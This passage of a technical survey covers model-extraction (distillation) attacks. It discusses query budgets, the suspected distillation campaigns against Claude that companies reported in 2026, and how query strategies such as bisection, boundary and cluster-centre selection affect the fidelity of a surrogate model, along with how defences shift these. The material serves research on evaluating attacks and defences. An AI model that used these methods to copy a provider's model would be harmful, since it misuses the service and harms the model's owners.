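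Libon and colleagues found that these strategies produced surrogates of similar accuracy. Better answers to hard problems may have made up for the lost breadth, or neither may matter much at this scale.

"Hard" here means that the target's first answer was wrong, not that the surrogate had high loss or low confidence. The attacker therefore needs the correct answers to identify hard queries. The rule also suits only an attacker who wants accuracy, because replacing the target's wrong answers lowers fidelity.

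### The matched-utility budget

If a defence makes the target's answers worse, ordinary customers also have to ask again more often. Libon and colleagues argue that an evaluator should allow the attacker at least as many tries as such a customer would need. Their matched-utility budget is

$$Q = D \times \mathbb{E}[T],$$

where $T$ is the number of tries until the target solves a problem and $\mathbb{E}[T]$ is its average over the problems. With a 70% chance of success on every try, the average is $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$, which gives about 7,470 queries for 5,231 problems.

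Accuracy alone doesn't determine this budget. Suppose the target always solves half of the problems on the first try and has a 40% chance per try of solving each of the others. Its accuracy is still 70%, but the average number of tries per problem is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2.5 = 1.75$, and the budget rises to about 9,150.

Libon and colleagues could estimate $\mathbb{E}[T]$ only from problems that the target solved within 16 tries. In the settings they concentrate on, where the target keeps an accuracy of at least 70%, these make up over 90% of the problems, but leaving out the hardest ones makes the estimate too low. At one stronger setting, the target solved only 67% within 16 tries. At such settings, even the underestimate was above four times the data budget (20,924 queries), the largest budget they tested. They ran the attack at 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 times the data budget and interpolated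 between those points to get results for the matched-utility budget.

Their verdict on the defence depended on the query budget they assumed, so tying that budget to something outside the experiment improves on using the size of a dataset. The weak point is the imagined customer, because people who ask a model a question often can't tell whether the answer is wrong and would stop after one try. The budget makes most sense for tasks where answers are easy to check, such as writing code that must pass tests.

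### Volumes that companies reported in 2026

Google and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have published counts for suspected distillation campaigns. The February figures below come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic's June figure comes from Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The September figures come from news reports of what Anthropic said, with the Alibaba count from Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and the others from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

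| Statement | Suspected operator | Period of activity | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | not named | not given | over 100,000 prompts |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | not given | over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million exchanges |
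| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu | June to July | over 3.4 million exchanges |

The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so they shouldn't be added together.

The smallest count is ten times the largest budget in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, and the largest count is about 15,000 times that budget. At its reported peak of nearly three million exchanges a day, the Alibaba campaign would have used 10,000 queries in about five minutes. The ranking of methods already changed between 100 and 10,000 queries, so the benchmark is a poor guide to which method would work best with millions.

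The counts are less precise than they look. They depend on the companies' own attribution, and Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips. An exchange may be one short question or one step of a long programming task. Anthropic says that resellers mix distillation traffic with other customers' unrelated requests, which makes it harder to decide what to count. It also describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times, so the number of substantially different prompts may be much smaller than the number of exchanges.

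An attacker can also get answers without using any of its query budget, by buying logs of other people's conversations with the target model. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought such logs.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new safeguards had reduced the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic estimated that attackers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. The number of exchanges may not have fallen by the same factor, because an attacker could send as many prompts as before and get much less reasoning from each.

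## What a fair comparison can show about which inputs matter

Suppose an experimenter has followed the earlier checklist for a controlled comparison, and strategy A beats strategy B. It is tempting to conclude that A's inputs reveal more about the target. The argument goes like this:

1. A and B had the same query budget.
2. Everything else that affects a surrogate was equal.
3. A's surrogate had the lower error.
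4. A's queries came mostly from one region of the input space, and B's did not.
5. Therefore, inputs in that region carry more information about the target.

Careful experimenters can make the first three statements true, but they have much less control over the fourth. The conclusion can be false even if all four are true.

### Objections to the experiment

The result may hold only at the budget tested. This is a good reason to name the budget in the conclusion (for example, "the region is more useful to an attacker with 1,000 queries"), but not to reject the comparison.

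A critic of the second premise can always suspect a difference that nobody thought of. Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) show in *MeaeQ* how large such a difference might be. They attacked text classifiers built on BERT, a pre-trained language model, and received only labels. Two of their strategies send random sentences from Wikipedia, with the attacker picking them all at once in the first and over several rounds in the second. Both strategies sample the same region, but with 600 queries to a news-topic classifier, their surrogates' average fidelity was 74.0% and 82.4%, respectively. Scores varied so much between runs that this gap of about eight points could be chance, or working in rounds may have helped the training.

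The experimenter can answer this objection by including two versions of a strategy that should perform equally well. The gap between their results gives a rough idea of how large a difference can be without being evidence about which inputs matter.

The third premise depends on the error measure, since one surrogate can have lower average error while the other has lower worst-case error. Specifying the measure solves this, but the conclusion then covers only information that helps lower that error.

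### What changes along with the region

Two strategies that sample different regions usually differ in other ways, such as the topics they cover or the number of examples they collect from each class. In MeaeQ, Dai and colleagues' method, the attacker first uses a ready-made language model to keep only the Wikipedia sentences that fit the target's task, for example those that resemble hate speech. The attacker then groups these into one cluster for each query in the budget and sends the target the sentence closest to the centre of each cluster.

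The table gives the average fidelity over ten runs, in percent. The uncertainty strategy selects sentences by entropy.

| Target | Queries | Random, all at once | Random, in rounds | Uncertainty | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2 | 44.3 | 53.2 | 75.8 |
| Hate speech | 574 | 47.7 | 51.0 | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| Film reviews | 120 | 53.4 | 55.2 | 56.3 | 65.3 |
| Film reviews | 320 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 72.6 | 79.9 |
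| News topics | 360 | 75.9 | 81.1 | 76.3 | 81.9 |
| News topics | 960 | 82.3 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 85.3 |

MeaeQ performs best in every row, but not necessarily because its sentences come from an especially informative region of the input space. When the attacker sent random sentences to the hate-speech detector, one class could outnumber the other by 30 to 1. At 191 queries, every surrogate trained on random sentences chosen all at once had the same fidelity, 45.2%, probably because they all gave every sentence the same label. A strategy that only made sure to collect enough examples of both classes would have done much better than these surrogates.

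The topic of the queries mattered too. For the film-review classifier, Dai and colleagues also tried choosing texts at random from other collections. With 320 queries, random texts from the target's own training data gave 84.7% fidelity, which was higher than carefully selected texts from Wikipedia achieved.

Topic and class balance are arguably part of what makes a region informative. If querying relevant sentences improves the surrogate more, they are better queries within this pool, whatever the reason. But that doesn't support a claim about difficulty, such as that the best inputs lie near the decision boundary, unless the hard and easy inputs cover the same topics and classes in the same proportions.

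In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) discarded training images according to difficulty. Every measure of difficulty they tested on ImageNet made the classes less balanced, which lowered accuracy, so they had to restore some of the balance.

An attacker who wants inputs near the target's boundary usually has to look near the surrogate's boundary instead, and so may miss the intended region. Sorscher and colleagues calculated the effect of using a misaligned boundary for the perceptron, a linear classifier equivalent to a one-layer neural network. They ranked labelled examples by their distance from an approximate boundary and kept only the nearest. If that boundary was 10 degrees off, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brought no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit was 46%. When boundary queries fail, they may have been near the wrong boundary,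 which an evaluator with access to the target can check.

### Four targets on a line

The step from the fourth premise to the conclusion is easiest to test on a target that takes a single number between 0 and 1 as input. Here, the information in an answer is how much it narrows down the possible targets, so an answer that rules out half of them gives one bit.

#### A single threshold

The first target returns "no" for inputs below 0.3 and "yes" for inputs above it. The attacker knows that there is exactly one threshold, but not where it is. Ten queries chosen by bisection, the halving search described earlier, shrink the interval that could contain the threshold to 1/1,024 of its original width. Ten evenly spaced queries shrink it to 1/11, which is about 93 times as wide.

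Each bisection query halves the interval that could contain the threshold, so the first query, at 0.5, gives one bit, as much as the last. The attacker gains by querying the middle of the remaining interval. The last three queries lie within 0.002 of the threshold because that interval has gradually shrunk around it, not because inputs near the boundary carry more information.

If the attacker sends the same ten inputs to a different target, with its threshold at 0.7, all ten answers are "no", because none of the inputs is above 0.5. The attacker then knows only that the threshold lies in the upper half, while ten evenly spaced queries would have narrowed it down to an interval of length 1/11. The inputs were valuable on the original target because the attacker chose each one based on that target's previous answers, so they lose this advantage on another target.

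#### Exact scores

The second target returns the exact score $wx + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are unknown. Two points determine a line, so any two distinct queries recover $w$ and $b$, whether they are at 0 and 1 or at 0.299 and 0.301. Every sensible strategy therefore reaches zero error, and no region is better to query than another.

More features don't necessarily require more queries. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) studies linear classifiers (not neural networks) whose owner explains each answer with the nearest input on the other side of the boundary. If "nearest" means straight-line distance, one query reveals the whole boundary, because the shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all $p$ features, the attacker may need up to $p+1$ queries. For a classifier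 with 100 features, the owner's choice of distance can raise the number of queries needed from 1 to as many as 101.

#### Noisy scores

The third target adds a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each score. If the attacker fits a line to $n$ answers by least squares, the slope has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of the queried inputs. The best choice is now to put five queries at each end of the interval, which gives $0.63\sigma$. Ten evenly spaced queries give $1.2\sigma$. Five queries at 0.295 and five at 0.305 give $63\sigma$, a hundred times the error of the best choice. If the score crosses zero at 0.3, these last queries are the ones nearest the decision boundary.

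#### A hidden interval

The fourth target is like the first, except that it also answers "no" between 0.6 and 0.7. An attacker who starts bisecting from a "no" at 0 and a "yes" at 1 gets a "yes" at 0.5 and then queries only below 0.5. The surrogate's threshold is almost exactly at 0.3, but the surrogate misses the interval between 0.6 and 0.7, so it is wrong on 10% of inputs. One of the ten evenly spaced queries, at 7/11, falls inside that interval. If the attacker places each boundary halfway between neighbouring queries with different answers, the surrogate is wrong on 4.5% of inputs.

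Bisection and even spacing had equal budgets and identical pools in every case, so the best queries changed because the target or its answers changed. These four targets are much simpler than an image classifier, and the original argument may be only about realistic networks, but the best queries can also change this way with more complex targets. In the experiments with CUTPURSE, for example, diverse and boundary queries helped on continuous features but apparently not on categorical ones.

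### Queries that repeat or complete each other

Even for a single target, how much information an input gives depends on the queries made before it. For the first target, with every threshold equally likely at the start, a query at 0.5 gives one bit. A query at 0.501 would give almost exactly one bit if the attacker made it first, but after the query at 0.5 it adds only about 0.01 bits, because its answer is almost certain.

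In general, if $\theta$ stands for the unknown target and $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two answers, the total information is

$$I(\theta; y_1, y_2) = I(\theta; y_1) + I(\theta; y_2 \mid y_1).$$

The second term is the information $y_2$ adds when we already know $y_1$. It is close to zero for near-duplicates, but it can also be larger than the information $y_2$ gives alone. With exact scores, one answer leaves infinitely many possible lines and a second leaves only one, so the pair is much more informative than either query alone.

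For linear classifiers, Otto and colleagues show how an attacker can find out in advance which labels would add no information. If two inputs get the answer "no", every point between them does too. If a straight line runs from a "yes" through a "no", every point beyond the "no" is also a "no". Combining these deductions is a standard optimisation problem that software solves quickly. Querying an input whose label can already be deduced is a waste, though the same input might have been an excellent first query. These deductions aren't safe for neural networks, because their boundaries can bend.

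Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, found the same effect in real images. Their method for very small budgets, TypiClust, learns a representation of the images without labels, sorts the images into clusters and picks the most typical image in each, meaning the one whose nearest neighbours are closest. When they picked typical images without clustering, accuracy dropped sharply, because the most typical images looked nearly the same. Picking random images from the clusters, which gave variety without typicality, also did worse than the full method.

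A comparison between strategies measures the value of whole sets of queries. If set A beats set B, that doesn't show that each query in A was a good one, because a query's value depends on the others in the set. Queries that are each useful alone can make a poor set if they all provide much the same information.

### How the best region changes with the budget

An attacker knows more after each query, so the best region to query can change as the budget grows. Sorscher and colleagues derived such a change mathematically for perceptrons. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and a "student" trains on part of the labelled set. Examples close to the boundary count as hard and distant ones as easy. The student does better with the easiest examples if the full set is small relative to the number of parameters, and with the hardest if it is large. They observed the same change in a ResNet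 trained on CIFAR-10, where they measured each image's difficulty by how wrong some briefly trained networks were on it.

Their explanation is that easy examples show roughly where the boundary runs, while hard ones show its details. A student with few examples hasn't learned the boundary's rough position yet and can easily overfit the details.

They also calculated that the information in each randomly chosen example falls towards zero as the dataset grows, because the student can predict most of the labels. If the experimenter instead starts from ever larger sets and keeps an ever smaller, harder share of them, the information per example settles at one nat, or about 1.44 bits.

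A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so the labels can't account for all of this information. Some of it must come from the selection, which ranks examples by their true distance from the teacher's boundary. An attacker isn't given that ranking. Pruning also begins with a fully labelled set, and all of those labels would count toward an attacker's query budget. The theory describes which labelled examples are worth training on. It supports a claim about which inputs to query only if the attacker can recognise those inputs before querying them.

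Sorscher and colleagues cite older results that are closer to extraction. When a committee of student perceptrons picks the inputs its members disagree on most, the information gained per label doesn't fall to zero. This may help explain why committee disagreement did best in the comparison at 550,000 queries, although a perceptron is far simpler than that target.

#### A model with two regions

Hacohen and colleagues explain the change with a model in which each region has its own learner. The easy region contains a share $p$ of all inputs. With $m_1$ queries there and $m_2$ in the hard region, the average error is

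$$p\,E(m_1) + (1-p)\,E(\alpha m_2).$$

Here $E$ is a function that falls as the number of queries rises, and a small $\alpha$ means the hard region needs many more queries. Their example uses $E(m)=e^{-m}$, $p=0.8$ and $\alpha=0.1$. One unit of budget is then the number of queries that cuts the error in the easy region by 63%. The table shows the average error for a total budget $m = m_1 + m_2$.

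| Share of queries in the easy region | $m=2$ | $m=10$ | $m=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.4% | 87.4% | 80.1% |
| 25% | 65.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 12.7% | 1.6% |
| 80% (random choice) | 35.4% | 16.4% | 7.4% |
| 100% | 30.8% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

At a budget of 2, using the whole budget on the easy region works best. Compared with random choice, moving a few queries to the easy region helps when the budget is below about 4.7, and moving them to the hard region helps when it is above that.

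In the column for a budget of 10, two fair comparisons support opposite conclusions about whether an attacker should prefer easy or hard queries, so an experimenter who runs only one could be misled. Easy queries alone give an error of 20.0%, compared with 87.4% for hard queries alone. But replacing some of the easy queries in a random sample with hard ones lowers the error from 16.4% to 12.7%. Wen and colleagues' comparison of the most and least valuable images may have the same problem.

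If the attacker instead wants to minimise the larger of the two regions' errors, the best share of easy queries is 1/11, or about 9%, at every budget, so in this model the change from easy to hard happens only when the attacker minimises the average error.

#### Tests on images

In Hacohen and colleagues' experiments, TypiClust clearly beat the other strategies at very small budgets but fell behind at large ones. It reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten labelled images and a training method that also learns from unlabelled images.

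Poor uncertainty estimates do not seem to explain why uncertain inputs do badly at small budgets, although a network trained on ten images does estimate its own uncertainty poorly. Hacohen and colleagues trained another network on all of CIFAR-10 and used its margins to select the most uncertain images. The results were even worse than with ordinary uncertainty selection. Hacohen and colleagues suggest that ordinary selection does less damage because its poor estimates make it behave more like random choice.

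A follow-up, *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023), tested the other half of the claim by reversing TypiClust to pick the least typical images. At large budgets, the reversed version beat random choice but did not match the best strategies. This is useful evidence because the two versions differ only in whether they pick the most or least typical images.

Both studies measured accuracy with true labels and had no target network to copy. If the goal is to reproduce a target's mistakes, the best region to query might change at a different budget than in these studies, or might not change at all. Hacohen and colleagues say that what counts as a small budget depends on the task, and they leave open how to find the budget at which the best region changes.

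### Extraction with 100 queries and with 3,000

Experiments on extraction fit this pattern fairly well at small budgets. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) allowed the attacker 100 queries to graph neural networks that returned only labels. The attacker passes every node of the graph through a network with random weights, groups the outputs into 100 clusters and queries the node nearest the centre of each. To build the surrogate, the attacker keeps this random network and trains only a small classifier on top.

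The table shows fidelity averaged over three runs on two of the graphs, Physics and CS. The figures for random choice come from the paper's main comparison, which appears to use the same set-up.

| Strategy | Physics | CS |
|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Farthest from the nodes already chosen | 77.2% | 55.0% |
| Smallest margin | 83.4% | 76.1% |
| Random choice | 87.8% | 74.5% |
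| Herding (keeps the sample's average close to the pool's) | 87.8% | 76.8% |
| Cluster centres | 92.7% | 79.2% |

Highest entropy and smallest margin are both meant to find uncertain inputs, but their results differ by 29 points on Physics. Picking the farthest node and picking cluster centres are both meant to cover the pool, but their results differ by 15 points on Physics and 24 on CS. This is probably because the farthest nodes tend to be outliers, while cluster centres are both varied and typical, like the images that TypiClust selects. Labels such as "uncertain" and "diverse" are therefore too vague to describe the regions in the conclusion.

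The comparison between random choice and cluster centres is well controlled because both use the same surrogate design and the same kind of answer. Cluster centres beat random choice on all five graphs in this part of the study, although with three runs, some of the gaps could be due to chance. Cluster centres also covered more classes at small budgets. As with MeaeQ, class coverage may explain much of the gain.

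Clustering should help less as the budget grows, because it can't make any difference once the budget is large enough to query the entire pool. When Dai and colleagues removed the clustering step from MeaeQ, fidelity fell most at the smallest budgets. But removing the filter for relevant sentences lowered fidelity at every budget they tested.

*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026) shows how a large budget can hide a real difference. The target uses a linear model, not a neural network, to predict costs from a customer's data, then returns the cheapest decision that satisfies some constraints. The attacker sees the decision but not the costs.

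One experiment compared queries near the surrogate's decision boundaries, queries in uniformly random directions, and an equal mixture of the two. With ten features and five decision variables, all three strategies had almost no error by 3,000 queries. This linear model has only 50 parameters, so the attacker had 60 queries for each one. An experimenter who looked only at this budget would conclude that it doesn't matter where the queries are placed.

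In a separate test with 15 or 20 features, uniform queries still had a much larger error after three rounds, when boundary queries had almost none. Boundary queries also reached a fixed low error with fewer queries. The region did matter there, but the advantage would have been invisible at a budget large enough for both strategies to succeed. (The uniform strategy also uses the surrogate to place its queries, so this isn't a comparison between adaptive and fixed queries.)

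A defence can change which inputs make good queries, even if the model stays the same. Boundary queries, for example, lose some of their usefulness if the owner expects them. Elmachtoub and colleagues tested a defence that sometimes returns a neighbouring decision, but only when the predicted costs are close to a boundary. Against this defence, the mixture had the lowest or nearly the lowest error at the budgets shown. In another test, the attack that stayed closest to the boundaries was weakened the most.

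In one case, the service can accept or reject each item independently. Its decisions then show whether each predicted cost is positive or negative, but not how large one cost is relative to another. No number of queries, from any region of the input space, can reveal these relative sizes.

### Experiments that would support the conclusion

To show that hard inputs are better queries, an experimenter should change the difficulty of the inputs and as little else as possible. One way is to sort the pool by topic and class, with a reference model not used in the attack, and then divide each group into small clusters. From each cluster, one input near the reference model's decision boundary goes into the hard pool and one far from it goes into the easy pool. Both pools then cover almost the same topics and classes, but the experimenter should still check the balance of the target's answers.

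The experimenter then builds sets of queries with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% hard inputs. Testing only the two extremes would miss cases like the budget of 10 in the table above, where a mixture is best. If fidelity rises steadily with the share of hard inputs, the conclusion is well supported. If it peaks in the middle, the two regions complement each other, and calling either one more informative makes little sense.

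The experimenter has to repeat this at several budgets, for example 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, and on several separately trained targets with different architectures. The five mixtures, three budgets, four targets and five random seeds require 300 surrogates. The same surrogates can be used to calculate every error measure, including average fidelity, fidelity on hard and easy test inputs, and the lowest fidelity in any group. If the results at 10,000 queries are all nearly perfect, the experimenter should concentrate on smaller budgets.

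A more direct way to test what a region adds is to start with a shared set of, say, 1,000 answers. The experimenter adds the answers to 100 hard queries to one copy and the answers to 100 easy queries to another, trains a new surrogate on each, and compares the improvements. This estimates the second term in the information formula, the value of new answers to someone who already has the old ones. Repeating the test with 100 or 10,000 starting answers would show how that value changes with the size of the starting set.

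Adaptive strategies need a further test because they choose inputs based on the target's earlier outputs. The experimenter can send the finished set of inputs to a second target and train a new surrogate on that target's outputs. If the set still outperforms randomly chosen inputs by the same amount, the advantage probably comes from the inputs themselves. If the advantage disappears, as it did when the threshold moved from 0.3 to 0.7, it came from adapting to the first target.

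Finally, the experimenter should train another surrogate on the same inputs with their true labels, as in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, but compare fidelity instead of accuracy. If this surrogate agrees with the target as often as the one trained on the target's answers, the inputs were useful for learning the task but revealed little about this particular network. Only the fidelity gained by training on the target's answers instead of the true labels counts as information about the target.
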